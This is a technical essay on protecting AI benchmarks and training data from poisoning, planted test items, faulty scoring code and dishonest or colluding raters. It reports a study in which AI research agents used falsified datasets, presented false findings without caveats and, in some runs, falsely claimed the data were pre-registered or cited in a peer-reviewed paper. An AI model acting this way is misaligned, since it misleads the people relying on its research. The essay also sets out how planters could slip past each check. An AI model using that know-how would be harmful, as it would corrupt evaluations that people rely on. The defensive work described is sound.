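The defence for image datasets was to publish a hash of every image. Six of the datasets adopted it, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Hashes help only if they cover the image itself and people check them. Some LAION releases had included hashes of the web address and caption but not of the image. Two older face datasets did have image hashes, but almost none of the download scripts checked them.

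Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

Because test sets are small, an evaluation's owner can avoid most of this trouble by saving copies of the images or pages on the day someone reviews them and running every test on those copies.

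### When an AI agent chooses the dataset

Software increasingly does the searching for datasets. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether AI agents doing research would pick up a falsified dataset and treat it as genuine. The researchers copied real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two altered versions for each topic, to shift the conclusion in opposite directions. The hiring data stopped in 2021, for instance, so they added invented studies from later years. They also gave each copy a misleading description file. They kept the copies in private repositories so that nobody else could download them, but made the repositories look public to the agents.

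The first experiment tested three agents on five topics, with two versions, three prompts and five repeats, for a total of 450 runs. No prompt mentioned the altered dataset, but the agents retrieved it in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6%, they included false findings in their work with no caveat or sign that they had noticed a problem. In another 9.8%, they included false findings with a caveat or some suspicion. They flagged the data in only 6.0% of runs, mostly for poor methods rather than tampering.

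Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 produced unqualified false findings in 55.3% of its runs, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.0%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 31.3%. A longer prompt that asked for critical analysis cut the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%, but did not reliably increase detection. Instead, the agents more often failed to find the data, or set it aside as unsuited to the question without recognising it as false. One agent also falsely claimed that the altered dataset was pre-registered, and another that a peer-reviewed paper cited it, when the paper cited the original.

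A separate experiment of 450 runs, 150 per condition, tested two remedies. The baseline used the shortest prompt from the first experiment. The "scientist persona" added instructions to be honest, rigorous and critical. The provenance audit kept the persona and added five checks: look for papers that use the dataset, check downloads and other signs of popularity, test for statistical anomalies, compare the dataset with related ones, and consider whether someone has manipulated it.

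| Share of runs in which the agent | Baseline | Scientist persona | Provenance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Produced false findings, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Flagged the data, fully or partly | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Unqualified false findings fell to 16.7% of runs under the persona and to zero under the audit. Full detection, in which the agent identified deliberate manipulation and not just bad methods, rose from 14.0% under the persona to 58.67% under the audit.

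The persona made agents more careful about their conclusions but hardly changed which data they used. The audit took effect earlier, by giving them something to check the data against. The genuine datasets were still online, so an agent looking for related data could find the one the researchers had copied. The comparison with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Papers and popularity were much weaker predictors. This ranking shows which checks most influenced the agents, but not necessarily which were most accurate, because the agents built the overall rating from the same five results.

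A determined attacker could fake some of these signals. Three of the four hosting sites count an owner's own downloads, and an attacker can use fake accounts to add approval. The altered datasets in the experiment had no supporting papers, and the researchers hadn't designed them to get past the audit. Comparing datasets is harder to defeat, but it requires an independent dataset on the same subject, which may not exist for a new benchmark.

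The audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false-positive rate of 2.0% according to Gyevnár and colleagues. Different agents tended to catch the tampering in different runs, so counting a flag from any of the three agents as a detection raised the detection rate under the audit from 77% to 96%. This would presumably raise false alarms too. A language model scored the runs, though it agreed well with a human on a 10% sample. All the data were tables on social questions, so results might differ for test questions.

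An owner vetting a benchmark can use the same checks without an agent. Comparing the hiring data with the publisher's original release would have exposed the invented studies at once, because the original doesn't contain those rows.

### What automated scans can and cannot find

Several tools scan a dataset for poisoned samples. Most are designed for training data, where an attacker often needs a trigger, which can leave a visible mark. LatticeFlow's *Data Poisoning* describes a scan that uses a language model to check each sample for things that don't belong in an ordinary question, such as invisible characters, odd emoji or special markers, and for answers that are harmful or unrelated to the question.

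The scan doesn't check facts. LatticeFlow, which sells the tool, acknowledges that the scan can't reliably detect when a correct answer has been replaced with a plausible false one, if the change leaves no structural sign. LatticeFlow recommends expert review for high-stakes data, but in its scoring guide it calls a dataset with a perfect score "clean and safe to use for training", which the scan can't establish.

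Another method measures how each sample would change a model during training. According to *GradSentry* (2026), a poisoned sample leaves a measurable pattern because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between a trigger and a response. The method checks samples one at a time, whereas clustering methods can fail when there are too few samples to form reliable groups. A test item with a wrong reference answer has no trigger, so there is little reason to expect it to produce this pattern.

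Scans have done badly even on training data when the poison reads like ordinary text. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so deleting samples at random would have worked slightly better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned samples.

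NSA recommends anomaly detection but calls filtering a best-effort task for which it can't yet prescribe precise methods. A planted test item may be especially hard for a scan to catch. For example, a multiple-choice question and its four options can all be sound while the answer key lists C instead of B, and the letter C is not anomalous in itself.

Even if a scan found the error, it couldn't show whether someone planted it or made an honest mistake, and *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) notes the same difficulty with false outputs from models. A scan is still worth running on a downloaded dataset, since it takes little effort and catches crude tampering. To catch the wrong letter in the answer key, someone who knows the subject has to answer the question without seeing the key.

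## Screening test questions, answers and scoring code

An owner can catch many false reference answers before admitting an item by having a second expert answer the question without seeing the reference answer. If the two answers differ, a third expert decides between them without knowing which one the contributor supplied. If the third expert concludes that the question has no single right answer, the owner rewrites or drops it.

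Reviewers should not see the reference answer, because they are more likely to accept flawed reasoning when it leads to the answer they expect. The owner should also assign reviewers at random, so that two contributors working together can't arrange to approve each other's items.

Suppose ten of 200 reference answers are false, and the second expert gets nine questions in ten right. The second expert will wrongly dispute about 19 of the 190 true answers and rightly dispute most of the ten false ones. The third expert then has about 29 answers to settle instead of 200. Most of the disputes come from the second expert's own mistakes, so a dispute is a reason to recheck the answer, not evidence against the contributor. A false answer gets through when the second expert makes the same mistake, which is more likely if the answer is plausible.

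Models can do some of this work cheaply. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares the answers of several models. If the models often disagree with the reference answer, that answer may be wrong, and if they disagree with each other, the question may be unclear. The method can miss an ambiguous question when every model reads it as its author did. The comparison should exclude the models under test, because if one of them makes the same mistake as a false reference answer, its agreement would count in that answer's favor.

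Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report 98% precision, meaning that nearly every item o1 called invalid was invalid. Of the invalid items, 93% had grading faults, such as code that rejected a correct answer because of its format. Only about one of the 100 questions had a wrong reference answer, so the trial is weak evidence of how well o1 would find wrong reference answers.

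Blind re-answering cannot detect a question that someone chose because it suits one model if the question is sound and its answer is correct. The owner can find such questions only later, from the results.

### Checking sources and running the scoring code

If an item cites a source, the reviewer finds the passage in it that supports the answer. This also catches copying errors. Truong and colleagues describe a Thai exam question whose correct option, seven, had become three, probably because scanning software confused two similar numerals. In MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, some questions lost their correct option when somebody cut five options to four. Other MMLU questions ask for the "second most common" case of something without naming a place or year, so a reviewer could not confirm the answer from any source.

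The owner has to run scoring code on submissions whose correct verdict is already known, because a small fault can be hard to spot by reading a long program. *Veritas* (2026) did this with the official scoring code of several benchmarks for AI agents.

| Test submission | Correct verdict | Faults that *Veritas* found |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer in different words | Pass | 47 of 500 MCP-Atlas tasks rejected it |
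| An answer that is nearly right | Fail | 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one part missing; 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks accepted a near miss |
| No action at all | Fail | In another 24 of the τ²-bench tasks, doing nothing passed the comparison of databases |
| The same answer again | Same as before | 72 of 500 MCP-Atlas tasks changed their verdict |

MCP-Atlas uses a model to judge answers, which may explain why the same answer could pass once and fail later. On a fourth benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong submission or rejected a correct one. One task there was to list genes whose activity differed between samples. Its code checked only the true genes on the submitted list and did not penalize wrong ones, so a contestant could have added any number of wrong genes.

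*Veritas* also describes a control for its auditing software, in which the software reported nothing on one evaluator and found a planted fault in another. This is encouraging, but one planted fault is far too few to estimate the software's sensitivity.

The owner should write the test submissions after the code arrives and keep them private, because a loophole is harder to expose if its author can guess the tests. The owner can also rescore a batch of real answers with the models' names removed or swapped, which shouldn't change the verdicts. The owner should run all of these tests on an isolated machine, since contributed code could do other harm.

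The code may still mis-score answers that nobody thought to try, so someone should regrade a sample of the models' real answers by hand or with independently written code. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts were wrong. Most of these came from code that rejected acceptable work, and the rest came from broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level on a machine whose system had no battery data.

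*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging a disputed failure by imagining five competent developers who get the instructions but not the tests. If they would have to guess what the tests require, the task is at fault, even if the model's work was also poor.

Passes need regrading too. A contributor who wants to raise a product's score would make the scoring code accept wrong answers, and an audit of failures alone can't detect this. *TestJack* (2026) treats a pass as "a starting hypothesis, never a conclusion". An auditing agent writes new tests to expose faults in each submission that passed, and another agent then decides which of those tests are fair.

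Automated audits are cheap enough to use on every contribution. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models checked each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring script against one another. Auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, and the findings exactly matched 83.3% of the issues experts had identified on a set of that size. The method also found 12 faults in another benchmark that its authors confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible to solve.

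### Do stronger models do better on the item?

After running several models on the test, the owner can look for items with odd results. Item discrimination measures whether stronger models do better on an item than weaker ones. In its simplest form, it is the correlation, across models, between the result on the item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the score on the rest of the test. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is clearly above zero for a useful item.

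A negative value means that weaker models tend to pass the item while stronger ones fail. An incorrect reference answer can cause this, because the stronger models find the correct answer and the scoring code marks it wrong.

Truong and colleagues show what this reasoning assumes. If a single total score captures everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

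P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. A stronger model then has a better chance on every item, so no item should correlate negatively with the total. Real tests often mix several skills. A perfectly good item on an unusual skill can have negative discrimination if the models that are strongest overall happen to lack that skill.

To test the method, the researchers ranked the items in nine benchmarks by a related statistic, each item's average correlation with all the others. Reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and found that up to 84% were flawed. No single statistic found every bad item in GSM8K, where an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid.

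The method also needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes and add little information. A test owner who has run only five models on a private test can't have much confidence in these statistics.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimates a guessing rate for each item, which is roughly the chance that even a very weak model gets it right. An unusually high rate may also be a sign of contamination. The remedy for a leaked item is to replace it, though its contributor may have done nothing wrong.

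Item discrimination is most useful for detecting false reference answers. It is much less useful for detecting a sound item that favors one product, because strong models in general may also do well on it.

### Differences between model families

A slanted item is easier to spot when the owner compares models with similar total scores. If six models all score about 70% but only the two from one company pass a certain item, overall ability can't explain the difference. In educational testing this is called differential item functioning, and examiners use it to find questions unfair to a group of students.

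The result of screening with AI models depends heavily on which models the owner includes. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by strength and collected 20 answers from each model to every item. They flagged an item when stronger models were less accurate on it, by more than chance would readily explain. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K using six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but 28.1% using a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-based models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged about half the items or more whichever models they used.

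Those rates are far too high for a flag to count as evidence of planting. Hu and colleagues attribute such anomalies to faulty items, scoring problems or a model's specialisation, and recommend examining the items and answers to find the cause. Cutting the group from six models to three also changed many of the flags, even when the weakest and strongest models were kept.

A single item that favors one model family is very weak evidence of planting. Ten such items from the same person are stronger evidence, but the owner can only notice the pattern if the provenance record shows who wrote each one.

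### Leaving out one contributor

In the 200-item example, one contributor's ten items put model B ahead of model A. Most items don't affect the models' order, because both models get them right or both get them wrong.

| | A alone right | B alone right | Same result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 honest items | 24 | 20 | 146 |
| 10 planted items | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All 200 items | 24 | 27 | 149 |

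The owner removes one contributor's items, rescores both models, and restores the items before repeating the process for the next contributor. When the ten planted items are removed, model A again scores higher than the other model.

A reversal isn't suspicious in itself when two models are this close. B leads by three items, so removing any batch that favours B by four or more items would put A ahead. In a random split of the 200 items into 20 batches of ten, each batch has about a 1.5% chance of favouring B by at least four, and the chance that at least one batch does is roughly a quarter.

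The size of the tilt is better evidence. The chance that ten items drawn at random from the 200 include *b* that only B gets right and *a* that only A gets right is

C(27, b) × C(24, a) × C(149, 10 − a − b) / C(200, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The planted batch favours B by seven. Adding up every combination in which *b* exceeds *a* by at least seven gives 0.000023, or about 2 in 100,000.

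But the owner has tested 20 contributors, and testing more batches makes it more likely that one will look strange by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 contributors the threshold is 0.25%, or 250 in 100,000, and the probability of a tilt as large as the planted batch's arising by luck is about a hundred times smaller. An owner who didn't know in advance which model to worry about should count tilts towards either one. This raises the probability to about 3 in 100,000, which is still far below the threshold.

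The correction for multiple tests begins to matter when there are many models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing 20 contributors on every pair takes 900 tests, with a significance threshold of 5.6 in 100,000. The planted batch of ten items still meets that threshold. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 3,800 tests, which lowers the threshold to 1.3 in 100,000, and the batch no longer meets it.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because tests of A against B share data with tests of A against C. Instead, the owner can shuffle the contributors' names among the items a few thousand times, record the largest tilt in each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as large as the largest tilt in the real data. The owner could also decide beforehand to test only the pairs that matter, such as the two models competing for a contract.

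### What leaving out a contributor can miss

The calculation treats an honest contributor's items as a random draw from the test, but people write about what they know. If a chemist writes ten chemistry questions and B is unusually good at chemistry, her batch may favour B as strongly as the planted one does. The figure of 2 in 100,000 makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't distinguish planting from specialisation.

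The owner can check how the models do on chemistry items from other contributors, or commission new ones from a chemist with no connection to her. If B leads on those too, the subject probably explains the tilt. If she is the only chemist and the owner can't find another, the owner won't be able to settle the question with statistics.

A planter can also spread the planted items across several accounts. Suppose seven accounts each supply nine honest items and one of the seven that only B gets right. The test contains the same 200 items, so B still wins. But a random batch of ten favours B by at least one item about 40% of the time, so none of the seven accounts would attract attention.

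Discovering that the accounts belong together might not be enough either. Their 70 items would favour B by about six on average, which a random set of 70 would match about one time in ten, because the 63 honest items dilute the seven planted ones. Pooling works better when the accounts plant most of what they submit. The groups should come from evidence such as shared payment details or sign-up dates, because an owner who searches for the worst-looking group of accounts will always find one.

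These limits matter most in close contests. B needed to beat A by only five items on the planted ten to overturn A's honest lead, and this method would have little chance of detecting five items spread over several accounts. Blind re-answering would still catch any of them with a false reference answer, because it checks each item separately.

### How common ordinary errors are

Four audits published in 2026 give some idea of how many faults an owner would find even if nobody had planted any. Each used a different method to select items, so their percentages aren't comparable.

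OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the February audit behind the 59.4% figure mentioned earlier. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

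OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and left 362 unexamined. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, since o3 would have passed those. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but the faults remained.

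OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a July audit led it to withdraw the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers recorded their opinions before seeing the automated analysis, but they could see the reference solution.

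OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, not counting any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter cleared. The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that let incomplete work pass. They named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A planted loophole would look like one of these faults, so a benchmark owner who relied only on agents might miss it.

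The FrontierMath corrections came from a review of the entire benchmark. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

The later review found a much higher error rate than Epoch AI had expected. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. The later review may have counted different things as errors, and the benchmark had grown in between. Even so, the experts' second reviews of a random sample were a poor guide to how many errors the later review would find.

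Making a problem public doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, either. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula and that apparently nobody had told Epoch AI. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake.

The March review of EVMbench was much smaller. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives the number of weaknesses as 117, while the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) counts 120. OpenZeppelin reviewed only those from audits dated after August 2025, because the models were less likely to have seen them in training. It concluded that four of these, all labelled high severity, could not be exploited. One supposedly let a user cancel the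 same order twice and collect two refunds, but the program clears the order's owner after the first cancellation, so a second attempt fails.

OpenZeppelin doesn't state how many items it read, so its result gives no error rate. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools, but anyone who can read the code can check its arguments. All four findings concern software for a single network, Tempo. That may be because much of the recent material came from Tempo, so the cluster isn't necessarily suspicious.

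### Why one item rarely reveals intent

None of the four audits shows that anybody introduced a fault on purpose. A simpler explanation for many of the faults in the SWE-bench benchmarks is that the tests came from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

Ordinary errors this common would make planted items hard to identify. Suppose 30% of the 190 honest items in the example are faulty, about the rate that OpenAI estimates for SWE-bench Pro, and all ten planted items are faulty too. An auditor who found every fault would have 67 faulty items, of which only ten were planted. A contributor asked about any one of those ten could plausibly call it a mistake.

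Looser definitions of a fault make the problem worse. *BenchMarker* (2026) used models to check multiple-choice questions for contamination, shortcuts to the answer and poor writing, and found at least one of these faults in 84% of the MMLU questions examined. At that rate, a flag gives almost no information about whoever wrote the question.

An owner can't treat every advantage for one model as suspicious, because honest errors don't always affect all models equally. Truong and colleagues report that correcting GSM8K, whose faults were apparently honest, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared. Sometimes the effect is more even. After the FrontierMath corrections, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

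A single item can have the same effect. One problem in SWE-bench Verified can only be solved with a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning mentioned the release that introduced the setting. A model without this knowledge would probably have failed. Here the fault was accidental, but someone who wanted to favour GPT-5.2 for what it remembered could have written the same test.

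The item itself doesn't show how the contributor came to write it. Working notes, earlier drafts and the edit log may show how an honest mistake developed, or that a correct answer was changed to a false one just before submission. The owner can repair a faulty item without deciding whether the fault was deliberate, but should record who wrote it and which models it helped. If later faults by the same person keep helping the same model, the owner will have reason to investigate.

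## Finding dishonest raters from their judgements

Ratings are harder to check than reference answers because many of them have no right answer. The owner can still compare raters with one another, by giving several people the same items and measuring how often they agree. Two people who choose at random also agree sometimes, so the common measures allow for chance. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is

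κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a rater is asked to pick the better reply in each of 1,000 pairs. She is honest on 900 of them and, to keep the arithmetic simple, always right. The other 100 pairs include a reply from model B, and she votes for B every time. B's reply is better in only half of these, so 50 of her ratings are false. She is right on 95% of all the pairs but on only 50% of B's. Her kappa against a perfectly accurate rater is 0.90 overall, which would satisfy most owners, but zero on B's pairs. Her votes raise B's win rate among her own ratings from 50% to 100%.

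The overall figure hides this because her honest ratings far outnumber the false ones. The owner should also calculate agreement separately for each model, topic and type of item, and choose these groups before looking at the ratings. Very small groups give noisy figures. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time will score 70% or less on about 7% of ten-item groups.

Agreement also can't show which of two raters is right. Raters who have coordinated their answers beforehand will agree perfectly, and an honest rater who contradicts them will look unreliable.

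### Gold questions

Gold questions let the owner check a rater without relying on other raters. The number needed depends on where the owner puts them. If the owner scatters 20 at random through the dishonest rater's work, each has a 5% chance of drawing a false rating, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the owner puts five among B's pairs instead, each has a 50% chance, and the chance that at least one draws a false rating is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If B clearly deserves to lose all five, the dishonest rater will get every one wrong.

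One wrong answer is weak evidence of dishonesty, though. An honest rater who slips on 5% of items everywhere has the same 64% chance as the dishonest rater of missing at least one of the 20 scattered questions, so that test can't be used to distinguish them. On the five questions about B, the honest rater has a 23% chance of missing at least one. An owner who flags anyone with two or more mistakes out of five would catch the dishonest rater 81% of the time and flag the honest one about 2% of the time. With ten questions and a threshold of three mistakes, those rates are about 95% and 1%.

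The owner can place the questions this well only by guessing which items a planter would care about. Obvious choices are items comparing close rivals and safety items on which a lenient rating would let a dangerous model pass. If the owner hasn't thought of a planter's aim, that planter will meet only the scattered questions.

Some projects use gold questions to screen annotators before the real work begins. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, annotators first rated and ranked 100 samples that had expert labels. Only those whose agreement with the experts met the project's thresholds could start the real work. A trial task like this doesn't stop someone who takes the test honestly and cheats later.

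Gold questions can also affect how hard raters work if pay depends on the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed a contract with a base wage and a bonus. The owner estimates a rater's effort from n gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test. As n grows, the test becomes more precise, and a rater can safely lower her effort towards the pass mark, which keeps the result uncertain. The variance of the result therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little over half.

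From this analysis, Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions that have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. They find candidates by taking the pairs of replies on which a reward model, trained to predict which reply people prefer, is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human choice for over 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. They advise using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can exploit a very small set.

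They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some gold questions were realistic, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider with the realistic questions. Realistic gold questions therefore seem better at separating careful annotators from careless ones, though the gap alone doesn't show that these questions made anyone more careful.

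A false vote is easiest to spot on pairs where the better reply is most certain, so a planter can vote honestly on those and favour B only when the replies are close in quality. The owner could have a panel of experts judge some close pairs in advance, but honest raters will often get these wrong too.

On matters of taste, the owner may have no right answer to check raters against. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes this as a basic difficulty with preference data. The lack of a right answer also makes comparing raters with an expert inefficient. Suppose 70% of people would prefer the first of two replies. A careful rater and an expert, each giving an honest opinion, would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a rater who flips a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time. On pairs like this, the owner would need about 240 comparisons to catch 80% of coin-flippers while wrongly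 flagging 5% of careful raters.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose instead to check raters for self-consistency by comparing each rater's answers when the same questions are repeated. They have tired or unskilled raters in mind and don't assume bad intentions. A rater who always votes for B is perfectly consistent, so this check would rank her among the best.

### Estimating each rater's errors

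An owner without gold questions can estimate the true labels and the raters' accuracy together. Dawid and Skene devised the standard method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

In their model, each rater has a table of error rates. If the labels are "harmful" and "safe", the table gives the chance that the rater says each one when the reply is really harmful, and again when it is really safe. The model assumes that these rates are the same for every item and that, given the true label, raters make their errors independently. For any one reply,

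P(harmful | ratings) ∝ π × h₁ × h₂ × … × h_M,

where π is the share of replies that are harmful and h₁ is the chance that the first rater would give the rating she gave if the reply were harmful. The owner works out the same product for "safe" and scales the two so that they add up to 1.

At the start, the owner knows neither the tables nor the labels. The usual solution is to begin with a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternate two steps:

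1. Treat the current labels as true, and use them to estimate each rater's table.
2. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label.

From the second round on, the first step weights each item by these probabilities. The process stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal judge 200 replies, half of them harmful. Ann and Ben are right 90% of the time, and Cal is right 60% of the time. Their ratings would typically look like this:

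| Ann and Ben | Cal says harmful | Cal says safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 49 | 33 |
| Both say safe | 33 | 49 |
| Disagree | 18 | 18 |

Cal is in the majority on 134 of the 200 replies, so majority voting estimates his accuracy at 67%. This estimate is too high, because whenever Ann and Ben disagree, Cal casts the deciding vote and is counted as right. The same method estimates Ann's and Ben's accuracy at 91% each.

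In the second step, Ann's and Ben's votes cancel out on the 36 replies where they disagree, so Cal's choice on those replies has only a 67% chance of being right. His estimated accuracy then drops to 61.5% in the next round and 60.3% in the one after, while Ann's and Ben's settle at 90%. The method has recovered each rater's accuracy without using any reference answers.

The tables can also show the direction of a rater's errors. Someone protecting a dangerous model might be accurate on safe replies and often wrong on harmful ones. But the rater who favours B would go undetected, because the statistical model uses constant error rates and her estimated rate would be an unremarkable 5%. To find her, the owner would have to fit the statistical model to B's pairs separately.

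Collusion is a bigger problem because it breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose five raters judge 1,000 items, and three of them agree to give the same false answers to 50. All five are right on everything else. The false answers win the majority vote, so the first step rates the colluders as 100% accurate and the two honest raters as 95% accurate. The second step then treats the colluders' answers as certain. Further rounds change nothing, and the honest raters are left looking like the dishonest ones.

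The owner might notice that the two honest raters disagree with the three colluders on the same 50 items. Whichever group is right, the other has erred together on all 50, which independent raters would hardly ever do. The owner can therefore tell that there are two camps, but not which one is honest.

Careless raters do less damage than colluding ones, even in large numbers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers, and majority voting fails but the Dawid–Skene method still converges quickly on the truth. However, majority voting is less affected when the assumptions behind Dawid–Skene are wrong. Collusion violates those assumptions, and so can using several copies of one model as raters, since the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

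### When most raters may be dishonest

One way to separate honest from dishonest raters is to look at how often each pair agrees. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) shows that honest raters' agreement rates follow a pattern set by their error tables, and uses that pattern to split the raters into two groups. With two labels, the method needs more than four honest raters. It can handle a large number of dishonest ones, but it can't tell which group is honest from the ratings alone. The data's owner has to know one trustworthy rater or assume that more than half are honest.

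*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why some outside information is necessary. It considers n raters and n items, each item having an unknown quality between 0 and 1. At least αn raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the owner's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including colluding and copying the reliable raters' habits. Each rater judges at most k randomly assigned items, and the owner judges k₀. The owner wants to find the best βn items, where β is a share chosen in advance.

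Suppose fewer than half the raters are reliable, and the reliable ones think the first three of six items are good. A dishonest group of the same size rates as though someone had shuffled the item numbers, so its members favor the last three, with the same spread of scores and the same frequency of slips. No calculation on the ratings alone can identify the honest group, because the data would look the same if the groups swapped roles.

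The owner can use their own ratings, the trusted sample, to decide which group is honest. If the owner rates five items on which the groups disagree, with a 90% chance of being right about each, there is a 99% chance that most of the owner's ratings will match the honest group's.

The raters may form more than two groups, but few can be large enough to contain all the reliable raters. If a fraction α of the n raters are reliable, they should form a cluster of at least αn people, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters that large. For example, if a quarter of the raters are reliable, the owner has at most four clusters to check.

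In a large project, two raters may have no items in common, which makes the clusters hard to see. The algorithm therefore first estimates the missing ratings, using the fact that reliable raters rank the items in roughly the same way. It then scores each rater's completed list against the owner's ratings and combines the αn lists that match best.

The main theorem requires

k ≥ Ω(1/(βα³ε⁴)) and k₀ ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)).

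If both conditions hold, the owner can identify, with probability at least 99%, βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn. The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times", and the theorem doesn't give the constants. Neither requirement depends on n, so an owner with a million items doesn't need to judge more of them than an owner with ten thousand.

The theorem requires a very large number of ratings from each of the other raters. If 40% of the raters are reliable, the owner wants the better half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the expression for k comes to 312,500 ratings per person, leaving out the unknown constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say this expression is probably not the best possible. The expression for k₀, which they show is close to the minimum, comes to about 780. The theorem shows that a trusted sample of fixed size can overcome a dishonest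 majority in principle, but it doesn't give a practical method for a test with 200 items.

The theorem also limits only the average loss of quality. If ε is 0.05, one in 20 of the chosen items could be worthless, and they could all come from the same model.

The owner can still use the idea on a small test. Steinhardt and colleagues have the owner rate items after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adjust their answers to match the owner's. If two camps of raters differ on only 5% of the items and the owner rates 20 items chosen at random, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them is disputed. It therefore makes sense to choose part of the trusted sample from the disputed items.

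### Finding an honest majority's skills

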